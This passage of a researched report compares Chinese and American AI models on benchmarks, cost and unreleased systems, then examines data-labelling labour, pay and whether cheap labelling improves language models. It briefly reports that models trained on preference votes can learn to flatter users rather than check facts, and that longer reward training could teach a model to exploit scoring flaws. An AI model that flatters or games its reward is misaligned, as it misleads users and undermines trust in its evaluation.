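| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forecast: time to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

The two indexes produce different results mainly because they weight their tests differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a commercial testing company, combines nine evaluations into a score out of 100, using weights chosen by its staff. K3 came third with 57. According to scaling01, tasks for agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the weight.

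The ECI relies less on hand-picked weights than the Artificial Analysis index does, and it includes difficult mathematics. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. A model that nearly matches the best models in coding and office work but is weaker in mathematics will therefore look closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI.

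The short lag on the Artificial Analysis index is uncertain because it depends on which US model K3 is compared with. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 came out 37 and 49 days before K3, which matches the figures of 1.2 and 1.6 months. But Artificial Analysis also called K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. If K3 is level with GPT-5.5, it was about three months behind, close to the estimate from the trend lines.

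K3's ECI score is also uncertain. scaling01 calculated it unofficially from Epoch's early results and figures that Moonshot had published, and got 155.5, with a 90 per cent range from 153.9 to 158.2. Comparing that range with Epoch's scores for American models, K3's lag could be anywhere from under five months to nearly eight.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. K3 was about 4.5 points behind Fable 5, or roughly four months of progress at that rate. Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six. Together, these estimates suggest K3 was about five months behind in general ability, and one to three months behind on the coding and agent tasks that dominate the Artificial Analysis index.

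The forecast starts from an estimated ECI score of 161 for Mythos Preview. If the Chinese frontier kept rising at its previous rate, it would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. Moonshot's trend is steeper and would reach 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement.

These forecasts assume that past trends continue. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, while on the ECI they would never catch up. scaling01 suggests that Chinese developers may have progressed faster on the Artificial Analysis index because its tests are well known and easy to train for, or because they learned from American models' answers. Luck could also be part of the reason, since the calculation uses the fastest-improving Chinese companies.

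### Why developers' own tests favour their models

When DeepSeek released V4, it said the model rivalled leading closed American systems, according to the US think tank CFR (2026). The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's tests did. Choosing tests that suited V4 could account for much of this difference, even if all the scores DeepSeek published are correct.

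CAISI's results show how this can happen. V4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. It averaged 91 per cent on those four, against 88 per cent for Opus. On the other five, which included hacking, software and abstract puzzles, V4 averaged 57 per cent and Opus 68 per cent.

CAISI's overall rating for Opus was 199 points higher than V4's, which means Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task. But a developer could publish only the first four results and truthfully report that V4 was ahead.

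Moonshot's choice of tests had a similar effect on K3. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, according to scaling01. None tested cyber skills, where CAISI and its British counterpart later found K3 well behind the best American models. None tested very long documents either, and few tested advanced mathematics. Moonshot ran all its tests at the model's maximum effort setting, which gives the best scores but takes more time and money.

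Contamination is a separate problem that occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, so the model can repeat answers it has seen. A developer can also train a model on many tasks that resemble the test without copying its questions. Private tests prevent direct copying, but they don't fully prevent training on similar tasks.

K3 also scored well on a private test, so contamination can't explain all of its success. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports its results on AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents from thousands of files. K3 scored 1,543, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501 and behind Fable 5 at 1,574. Moonshot could not have trained on the questions, so K3's strength in this kind of work appears to be real.

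The choice of tests can affect the apparent trend as well as the size of the gap. In the spring, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the gap was widening on CAISI's tests but had stayed fairly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. Both used the same kinds of public models, so the results probably differ because the two count different skills.

### Do American companies have stronger unreleased models?

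All these comparisons cover only public models. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, noted that the July rankings placing K3 near the top excluded Anthropic's Mythos because it was not public.

The best evidence that such rankings understate the American lead also concerns Mythos. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 found in Anthropic's documentation that its staff had been able to use a version since 24 February. Fable 5, released to the public in June, scored 160 on the ECI, about the same as the 161 estimated for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff may therefore have had a model of this strength about three and a half months before the public did. This is only one case, and the February version may have been weaker than the one announced in April. The estimated score for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, with a range of 158 to 166.

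K3's lag depends on when an American model first reached K3's level, so a stronger hidden model doesn't necessarily increase it. K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so including Mythos would change K3's distance from the best model but not that date. The lag would grow only if it were counted from when American companies first had each model internally. If the six weeks between internal use and announcement were typical, it would grow from about five months to six and a half.

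A fair comparison would also have to count from when Chinese companies first had their models internally, and those dates are mostly unknown. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it was "quite possible" that China had very good private models, but gave no evidence of this. The same article reported that in June David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months.

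scaling01 also suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 by July and were holding them back. That was speculation at the time. American companies did release enough new models to push K3 well down the rankings by mid-September. This suggests that some stronger models were close to ready when K3 came out, though it doesn't prove that they were finished.

### Where Chinese models lead or tie

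The clearest Chinese advantage is price. In August, a Bloomberg analysis found that the best American systems still led on benchmarks but that cheaper Chinese ones were increasingly winning customers, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026). On the Artificial Analysis index's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost an average of $0.04 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $0.32, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. These two Chinese models were also weaker, scoring 44 and 51 respectively, against 57 for K3.

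K3 is a less clear bargain. It cost $0.94 per task on the same index, about half as much as Opus 4.8. But on the longer AA-Briefcase tasks it cost $10.57 each, more than Opus 4.8. It took an average of 83 steps, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed nearly an hour. The price per token doesn't show how much a whole task costs. *China is rapidly closing the gap with the US in artificial intelligence*, an account of Bloomberg's reporting, gives K3's price as about $15 per million output tokens and Fable 5's as $50.

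Low prices have helped Chinese models attract programmers. In the 30 days to 7 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. China Daily reported that it was the most-used model there.

In coding, the Chinese lead is limited to certain tasks. K3 came first on Arena for building web pages, and scaling01 placed it level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Faster code lets AI researchers run more experiments on the same chips. But on a broader test of practical programming that Bloomberg cited, K3 came sixth with 85 per cent, behind OpenAI's best model at 89.5 and Anthropic's at 89.1.

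Chinese companies are also strong in video generation. Business Standard (2026) reported in August that ByteDance's Seedance had overtaken all its rivals. Two months earlier, the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) had judged in *别再问追没追上* (2026) that Chinese video models still trailed in long professional videos, built-in sound and keeping characters and scenes consistent between shots. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 between the two reports, so both may have been right at the time.

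虎嗅网 also judged Chinese models level or nearly level in ordinary Chinese conversation and reading documents, and among small models that run on a personal computer. It expected them to need another one to two years to catch up on long, complex coding jobs, where users complained that the models lost track of information or misused tools. These judgements rely heavily on downloads and online forum comments, which are weaker evidence than controlled tests. But Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gave China Daily a similar assessment, saying Chinese models could have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks but were weaker in demanding reasoning and the use of tools.

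## Fieldwork and official figures on data-labelling workers in China and the United States

Labelled data is one of the inputs behind these scores. Chinese labellers earn little, but American companies buy much of their labelling from countries where workers may earn even less, so cheap labelling may not give China the advantage that people often assume. The two countries differ more clearly in how they organise the work. In China, local governments help to find workers and pay for workplaces, while the US government leaves labelling to companies.

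### How people label a road scene, a cell and a chatbot's answers

A self-driving system learns from recordings in which somebody has marked every car, pedestrian and obstacle. Zhang Zhishuo does this work in Xuzhou, Jiangsu province. He draws a three-dimensional box around each object in laser scans of roads, which appear on his screen as clouds of green dots. According to 交汇点新闻's *AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (2026), he earns between a few fen (hundredths of a yuan) and a little over 0.1 yuan per box. Software now draws many boxes first and the labeller corrects them, which can cut the time for one image from five minutes to one minute.

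A reviewer then checks the boxes and returns faulty work for correction. One entry in 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets wanted in Beijing, specifies 99 per cent accuracy for labelled recordings of human movement. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) quotes a supervisor who spent half a month teaching people to label laser scans and said they needed two or three months to get good at it. Trainees are so slow that they often earn less than a minimum salary.

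Medical data needs labellers with medical training. *有大厂开出月薪4万元 AI训练师到底是干什么的？* (韩, 2026) describes a Hangzhou company whose software looks for signs of disease in bone-marrow cells. Doctors label the cells on microscope slides. The company's staff throw out samples whose labels are wrong, unclear or inconsistent, train the model on the rest and test it on new data. If the model makes mistakes, they adjust it and test again. Healthy and diseased cells can look very similar, and one of the company's trainers said that a single badly labelled slide could mislead the whole model.

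To improve a chatbot, a labeller reads a question and two possible answers, then picks the better one by following written guidelines. If a reviewer disagrees, the pair goes back, and if the guidelines turn out to be unclear, the whole batch may have to go back too. The developer uses the finished comparisons to train a separate model that gives each answer a score, r. That model estimates the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B as

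P = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the benchmark formulas. Training then rewards the chatbot for answers with high scores.

Wu and colleagues found that labelling for language models is more experimental than older kinds, and that each batch often needs extensive rework. Under piece rates, that rework would greatly reduce a labelling company's earnings, so one company in Chongqing persuaded its client to accept monthly salaries instead.

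### Chinese labelling bases

Large Chinese developers mostly keep labelling in China but move it from the coast to poorer provinces such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Henan. Wu and colleagues call this "inland-sourcing". They studied it at 11 sites between July 2019 and January 2024, spending eight to 70 days at each. They interviewed 192 people, of whom 102 were labellers, team leaders or supervisors. The others were mainly managers, engineers, officials and journalists. The researchers found three kinds of workplace.

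| Workplace | Usual number of workers | Clients | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling base | 50 to 100 | One technology company | Confidential data |
| Labelling factory | 500 to 1,000 | Several companies | Large or specialised projects |
| Broker | About 20 | Several companies | Automating simple work and subcontracting the rest |

The bases depend on local governments. Under a typical agreement, the technology company pays no rent for at least three years and reduced rent for the next five, and the government covers running costs. One base opened in 2018 in a part of Guizhou where officials had resettled poor villagers. In return for free premises and subsidies, the company agreed to create local jobs and give priority to women with little education, middle-aged women and divorcees. The local government also paid for a room with surveillance equipment where workers could handle the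 company's most sensitive data.

Cheap labour doesn't fully explain the arrangement, because a base often costs a company more than a broker would, even after subsidies. An engineer told the researchers that the data a company labels can reveal what it plans to build next, so large companies want to keep it away from outsiders. Chinese rules also make it hard to send data abroad, and few large low-income countries have many Chinese speakers, though language matters less for labelling images.

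The subsidies also protect companies from some of the cost of uneven demand. Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, an essay from the same programme of fieldwork, describes orders that arrive in waves. When orders ran out, centres sent workers to government training sessions that were really basic labelling exercises. Anyone who signed in received 50 yuan a day, about $7. The payments gave workers some income between orders, but also kept them available to the company at public expense.

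It isn't always clear who employs the workers. Wu and colleagues describe them in one passage as employees of the local partner and in another as direct employees of the technology company. Sixth Tone adds that a centre's legal representative was often the secretary of the local community. A worker with a complaint about pay might therefore have to take it to the official who handed out the jobs.

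Long visits and interviews are good evidence of how these workplaces operate and why companies use them, but they can't show how common each kind of workplace is. The researchers gained access through insiders and found some interviewees through earlier ones, so their claim that bases are the main Chinese model needs other evidence. They made eight of their 11 site visits before the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Their evidence on labelling for chatbots comes mostly from the last three sites, where they recorded 29 interviews.

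Company figures need even more caution. One technology company told the researchers that its own bases labelled data with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy, better than most of its contractors. The company measured this itself, and accuracy depends on how hard the task is and who decides the right answer, so the figure doesn't show that Chinese labels are better than American ones.

### What the Chinese government plans and counts

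In December 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and three other government bodies set a target for the data-labelling industry to grow by more than 20 per cent a year up to 2027. NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2025) lists measures to achieve this, including tax breaks, government purchases, training, and vouchers that help labelling companies pay for data and computing power. The plan does not give the industry's starting size, so it will be hard to tell whether it has met the target. The plan also has no provisions on labellers' pay or hours.

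The National Data Administration, China's data policy agency, first chose seven cities as labelling pilots: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By the end of June 2026, about 140,000 people worked in labelling there and had labelled more than 119 petabytes (119 million gigabytes) of data, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). In August the agency announced pilots in 32 more cities, focused on manufacturing, healthcare and transport, according to China Daily's *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (2026).

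Petabytes are a poor measure of labelling because they count file size, not the amount or quality of work. A short video can take up more space than thousands of ranked chatbot answers, even if the answers took far longer to judge. The agency also promotes the industry it is counting. The 140,000 jobs could include people who do very different work, because the NDRC's definition of labelling covers filtering, cleaning and checking data as well as adding labels.

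The official figures don't add up to a national total either. 交汇点新闻 reported nearly 19,000 workers at 132 companies in Jiangsu in September 2026. *Datenannotation* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster's international service, gave more than 16,000 workers at 135 companies in Guizhou, including people who collect data. In October 2023, Sixth Tone's *Across China, an Unseen Rural Workforce Is Shaping the Future of AI*, reported from Shaanxi, cited an expert's estimate of nearly two million labellers in all of China. The article doesn't explain the estimate, which may include students and part-time labellers.

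Jiangsu's figures also suggest that official totals cover more than basic labelling. The province put the size of its industry at over 3.3 billion yuan. If that is annual revenue, it comes to about 174,000 yuan per worker, while a basic labeller there earns 36,000 to 48,000 yuan a year. The rest may come from specialist work, software or other data services, or from work that Jiangsu companies pass to cheaper places.

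China's government increasingly wants educated labellers. Zhang (2026) reports in *China launches national committee to strengthen data-related talent development* that the National Data Administration and the education ministry set up a committee in November 2026 to improve vocational training for data work by 2030. Better courses could help students get specialist jobs, but vocational schools have supplied some of the industry's worst-paid workers.

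### Pay and conditions in China

According to the newest reporting, a basic labeller earns 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month. At eight hours a day, 22 days a month, that is 17 to 23 yuan an hour, or roughly $2.40 to $3.20. The table compares this with other reports, which cover different jobs and places and so don't form a trend.

| Date | Workers | Monthly pay in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Student intern in Shandong | Just over 1,000 | Interview with the student |
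| 2019 to early 2024 | Interns at a broker's subcontractor | About 2,000 with allowances | Supervisor |
| 2019 to early 2024 | Full-time staff at the same subcontractor | 3,000 to 4,000 with commission | Supervisor |
| October 2023 | Labellers in Qingjian, Shaanxi | 4,000 to 5,000 | Interviews at one company |
| August 2026 | People recording movements for robots in Shenzhen | 6,000 to 7,000 | Interviews |
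| September 2026 | Basic labellers in Jiangsu | 3,000 to 4,000 | Local reporting |

Job advertisements suggest higher pay. 韩 cites a 2025 recruitment report in which the average advertised pay was 6,479 yuan a month nationally and 9,063 in Beijing. But the report put labellers in the same category as "AI trainers", who may develop models as well as label data. Huawei was offering AI trainers in Hangzhou 20,000 to 40,000 yuan, and a few jobs like that can raise the average without raising the pay of people who only label data.

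Labellers paid by the piece have to work fast to earn even modest pay. At 0.1 yuan per box, a labeller would have to complete 35,000 boxes to earn 3,500 yuan, or one every 18 seconds for 22 eight-hour days. Software makes this pace easier, but buyers can also pay less per label as the work gets faster. A Nanjing manager told 交汇点新闻 that a single label could fetch dozens of yuan in 2016 but now rarely fetches 10, and that buyers and sellers sometimes haggle over fractions of a fen.

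Automation has also made jobs less secure. A Xuzhou company that opened in 2025 once had more than 100 employees and over a million yuan in monthly revenue. By September 2026 it had just over 20 full-time staff and revenue of little more than 100,000 yuan. Yet 韩 reports that advertised demand for labellers and AI trainers rose by 30.3 per cent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, probably because the work is becoming more specialised. One engineering project offered 100 yuan for each labelled drawing, but people without the right training couldn't do it.

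For some rural workers, labelling is still better than the alternatives. He Jie, a mother with a disability in one leg, told Sixth Tone in 2023 that the job had given her financial independence. She earned 4,000 to 5,000 yuan a month in Qingjian, a county where government employees typically earned around 2,000. About 70 per cent of her company's employees were mothers born in the 1990s, and the company offered flexible hours and childcare. Many had grown up without their parents, who had left to work in cities, and they wanted to stay with their own children.

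But her company may not be typical, because it is a social enterprise with government backing. A journalist who visits during working hours also mostly meets people who have stayed. Some of the article's numbers are inconsistent. She reportedly checked more than 20,000 images a day, at rates starting at a few fen each. Even at two fen, she would have earned 8,800 yuan in 22 days, about twice her reported pay. Perhaps 20,000 was a peak, or she wasn't paid for every image she looked at. In the early days she could earn up to 8,500 yuan with overtime, but by 2023 that had become less common.

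In its essay, Sixth Tone compares labelling to a production line and describes damage to workers' eyes and nerves. Managers often moved mothers with many duties at home to simpler tasks, which let them keep working but probably kept them out of the better-paid teams.

A newer job is recording movements for robots. 虎嗅网 reported in August 2026 on graduates in Shenzhen who wore camera helmets weighing several pounds for eight hours a day. They took goods off supermarket shelves or folded clothes, repeating the same movement hundreds of times. Recording a face or an unwanted sound could make a session of tens of minutes worthless. Early workers earned 8,000 to 10,000 yuan a month, but pay fell to 6,000 to 7,000 as companies standardised the work.

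### Students who had to label data to graduate

Some Chinese vocational schools have made students label data as a condition of graduating. Zhou and Chen (2023), in *China’s AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, interviewed a former student in Shandong, whom they call Lucy. In March 2021 her school placed her whole class at a labelling company for four months. She worked eight hours a day for just over 1,000 yuan a month, about 80 per cent of the local minimum wage. Lucy had enrolled to learn programming, but she spent the placement sorting audio, tagging children in surveillance footage and telling trees from pedestrians.

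Schools sometimes took part of their students' pay. One manager said his student interns worked eight hours a day, six days a week, for 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, of which their schools kept 600 to 1,000. A recruiter said schools could take as much as half. Managers preferred interns because they could pay them less and didn't have to contribute to their social security.

In 2021, 1,461 students brought in just over 19 million yuan for the labelling company Mengdong, whose founder also ran a vocational school. That is about 13,000 yuan per student, or about 1,100 yuan a month if they worked all year, before the company's costs. The company said that it paid its students and that rural students could work to offset their school fees.

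Some of the work was upsetting as well as badly paid. In 2020 a team made up mostly of female vocational students screened violent and pornographic material to train a moderation system for NetEase, a Chinese technology company. A researcher described a student who lived in a company dormitory and could not go home for six months.

In January 2022 China's education ministry required employers to pay interns at least the minimum wage, barred schools from taking commissions and banned placements in "simple, repetitive work". Complaints continued. That March, Baidu opened a labelling centre with a vocational school in Jiuquan, in the poor province of Gansu, and received 30 million yuan from the city government. A student later wrote on the mayor's public message board that the school had forced more than 160 students to label data for Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu said it was not aware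 of this.

These accounts show how schools could force students into labelling, but they are much weaker evidence of how many students this affected. One business owner guessed that interns made up 20 to 30 per cent of China's labellers, while a manager put the share at his own company at 60 per cent. Most of the cases date from 2018 to 2022, so they can't show how well schools follow the rules in 2026.

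### Workers for American companies

American companies generally buy labelling through online platforms or from outsourcing firms. On a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a company posts small tasks and people in many countries complete them. Outsourcing firms hire people to work in centres, often in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Outsourcing costs the client more but makes it easier to train workers, check their labels and protect data.

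Wu and colleagues put pay at a few cents per task on platforms and little more than a dollar an hour at outsourcing centres in poorer countries. A basic labeller in Jiangsu in 2026 earned at least twice that hourly rate, though the comparison is loose because the dollar figure comes from older studies and isn't broken down by country. Some Chinese interns earned about as little as workers at these centres. Even so, there is no clear evidence that Chinese developers pay less for basic labelling than American ones do. Whether low wages improve the models is a separate question.

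Wu and colleagues did no fieldwork on the American side and relied on earlier research, so their comparison is stronger on the Chinese bases than on American contractors. It still shows a difference in policy. The US government required the chip factories it subsidised to pay certain minimum wages, but it did not extend those rules to data labellers at home or abroad.

Specialists can earn far more. Fan Yang of the University of Melbourne has been interviewing labellers in China and Australia, and had spoken to ten by August 2026. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, reports that people with doctorates or similar qualifications in richer countries can earn 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour. Workers on general tasks normally made as little as six Australian dollars a day, or less. An hour at 400 dollars pays about as much as 67 days at six dollars. But specialist tasks are rare, and the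 daily figure may include long waits between tasks. Ten interviews are enough to show that such differences exist, but too few to calculate average pay.

Platform workers in both supply chains face problems that hourly rates don't reflect. The workers Yang interviewed had no formal employment contracts and often didn't know which company would use their labels. They had little chance to appeal when their work was rejected, and couldn't tell whether a person or an AI system had judged it. American platforms generally pay when a worker submits a task, but Chinese companies often pay only after the work has passed a check, so a labeller can spend hours on a task and receive nothing. Workers in China can't legitimately switch to the American platforms, and those who use software to hide their location risk losing their accounts.

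Companies want to keep experienced labellers because training replacements costs money, but many labellers leave because of the low pay. Yang found that some companies had responded by recruiting disabled people through local government programmes. These workers were less likely to quit because they often had no other job options.

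## Whether cheap labelling makes better models

Around 2018, many people expected cheap labelling to help China overtake the United States in AI. Their argument suited the leading systems of the time, which recognised faces, goods and street scenes. It is much weaker for language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text.

### The argument of 2018

The best-known version of this argument came from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reported a speech in which Lee compared China's data to Saudi oil and predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI within five years. Lee's book *AI Superpowers* appeared the same month. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Pressman and Chandler, 2018) reported Lee's view that AI had moved from an age of discovery, which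 needed brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers with a lot of data would win. China had more than 800 million internet users, who did more of their daily business by phone than Americans did.

The New York Times' *How low-wage workers in data factories are boosting China's AI ambitions* (2018) pointed out that data is useless until somebody sorts it, and suggested that labelling might be the one Chinese strength the United States could not match. A manager at the labelling company Mengdong told TIME, in *‘AI Farms’ Are at the Forefront of China’s Global Ambitions*, that its labour cost a tenth of what overseas competitors paid. The combined argument is that AI needs labelled data, labelling needs many workers, and China has plenty of data and cheap workers, so Chinese AI should improve faster.

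There was some evidence that cheap labelling made models better. AInnovation, a Beijing company, had built an automatic till for a bakery chain, but nearly a third of the time it had trouble telling muffins from doughnuts or pork buns. After labellers worked through photos from the shop, accuracy reached 99 per cent, according to the project manager. The same manager once had 20,000 supermarket photos labelled in three days for a couple of thousand dollars, or about ten cents each.

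For larger projects, labellers' wages could determine what a company could afford. Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition start-up, spent $31 million on labelled data in three and a half years, according to *Data. China's success at AI has relied on good data* (Portilla, 2020), a summary of an article in The Economist. The article credited Megvii's success to this data, because any new programming graduate could use its algorithms. If labour had cost ten times as much, the bill could have reached $310 million, a large sum for a company then worth about $4 billion.

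Lee's forecast was wrong for language models. In September 2023, when the five years were up, no Chinese model had matched GPT-4. But Lee also based the forecast on capital, engineers and government support, so its failure is only weak evidence about labelling.

### American companies can hire cheap labellers too

Low wages at home give a country an advantage only if its competitors can't pay similar wages elsewhere. American companies can do so through contractors whose workers in poorer countries earn little more than a dollar an hour. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, describes the whole global industry as dependent on such undervalued workers. In 2018, South China Morning Post's *AI promises jobs revolution but first it needs old-fashioned manual labour* reported that some Chinese labellers earned as little as 10 yuan an hour ($1.47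 at the time), so they were not obviously cheaper even then. Mengdong's claim of a tenth makes sense only in comparison with labellers in rich countries.

Buyers outside China can also hire Chinese labellers. Sapien, a labelling company based in San Francisco, employs people around the world, particularly in China, according to ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025). A manager at the company told Feng (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, to imagine drawing boxes around cars for 40 hours a week.

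Chinese developers also buy from foreign suppliers. Palazzolo reported in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an Australian labelling company, works for several of them. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies expert-written training data, plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Chinese labellers probably can't supply everything these developers want, since foreign companies would otherwise have little to sell them.

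Low prices did not protect China's labelling companies either. The New York Times visited one in Henan province that had 300 workers and planned to expand to 1,000. Yet about half of Henan's labelling companies went out of business the same year as orders dried up, according to a magazine report cited by chinastory.cn (2019). Du, a labelling executive quoted in the same article, said companies survived because of their accuracy rather than their low prices.

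### Why language models need fewer labels

A recognition system learns from pairs, each made up of a picture x and a label y that a person has added. Training adjusts the system to reduce

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the system gives to the person's answer. Without a label, this kind of training has no answer to aim at. A new shop, camera or type of road can mean another round of labelling.

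During pretraining, a language model reduces almost the same quantity:

−log p(next word | earlier words)

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in existing text, so the text already contains the right answers. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that properly paying the people who wrote that text would be the largest cost of making a model. Developers seldom pay them, so cheap labellers save almost nothing at this stage.

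DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on about 1.5 million examples, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. That is nearly ten million tokens of ordinary text per example. The examples matter more than this ratio suggests, but people don't have to write all of them.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, shows how far a developer can get with little labelling. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without human examples of reasoning. According to the company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding questions, it ran the model's code on test cases. A smaller program checked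 each answer's layout.

Each answer then got a score showing how it compared with the other 15:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward. If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. Developers using this method therefore need questions of suitable difficulty more than they need large numbers of labellers.

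R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek used some human data for the final R1. Annotators rewrote samples of the reasoning in a more natural style, a language model generated more examples in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on several thousand such examples before further reinforcement learning.

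The scores below are percentages from the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on the first examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

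The first training examples made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, and later training restored its mathematical ability. Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, when DeepSeek rewarded answers that users would probably find helpful. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, compared the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the reward model to score helpfulness.

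Guo and colleagues concluded that the key lay "not in large-scale human annotation" but in hard questions, reliable checking and enough compute. This is DeepSeek's account of its own model, though R1's scores at each training stage support it for mathematics and code. R1 also benefited from human work that DeepSeek did not commission, such as the exam and contest problems used to train the model.

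The method works less well when a program can't check the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs for this reason. It also limited training on preference scores to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

### Human and synthetic preferences on the same budget

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy comparisons from people or generate them with AI. They estimated that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one or two cents. $100 therefore bought 76 human comparisons or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones for training a helpful chatbot.

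Three small open-weight models were trained on human data and, separately, on synthetic data. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Human data did better on helpfulness only at $13,000, in two of the three models, and it never caught up on summarising.

Cheaper labour would not change these results much. At a tenth of the wage, the 10,000 human examples would cost $1,300 instead of $13,000. Human data would then be competitive at a lower budget, but each example would still cost about 13 times as much as a synthetic one. Any serious AI company can afford $13,000 anyway. Quality also mattered, as one widely used set of human preferences did much worse than another, even after the researchers cleaned it.

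The experiment is weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far larger. An AI judge picked the winners, though it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. The synthetic data also came from models that other developers had already trained, and the price of a cent or two per example doesn't include the cost of that training.

### Experts and practice environments

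Developers still buy a lot of human data, but more of it now comes from specialists. Votes on which answer people prefer are a crude signal. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the labelling industry, explains that models trained on these votes can learn tricks such as praising the user instead of checking facts. Developers therefore pay lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade answers, and buy solved problems in mathematics and coding.

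This work pays far more than drawing boxes. Surge AI, which reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, paid around $30 an hour. In October 2026 recruiters advertised $400 an hour for lawyers, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 per cent of it from companies that build large models, and paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). In November its chief executive announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion (Foody, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026).

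Companies are also building practice environments, simulated software in which a model learns by trying to complete tasks. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them. Someone has to invent realistic tasks and a way to check the model's work, but the model can then attempt each task many times, so the designer's skill matters more and the hourly wage matters less.

If China has a wage advantage in training language models, it is more likely to be in expert work than in basic labelling. Huawei's highest advertised pay for AI trainers in Hangzhou is 40,000 yuan a month, or a little over $30 an hour. The jobs are too different to compare this directly with American lawyers' pay. Mercor recruits experts worldwide, so its American customers can also benefit from lower wages abroad.

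### What a million hours of labelling costs

A million hours is about a year's work for 470 people, close to the number employed at a small Chinese labelling factory. The table shows the wage bill at different pay rates, assuming everyone works equally fast and well.

| Workers | Hourly pay | Wages for a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing centres used by American companies | A little over $1 | A little over $1 million |
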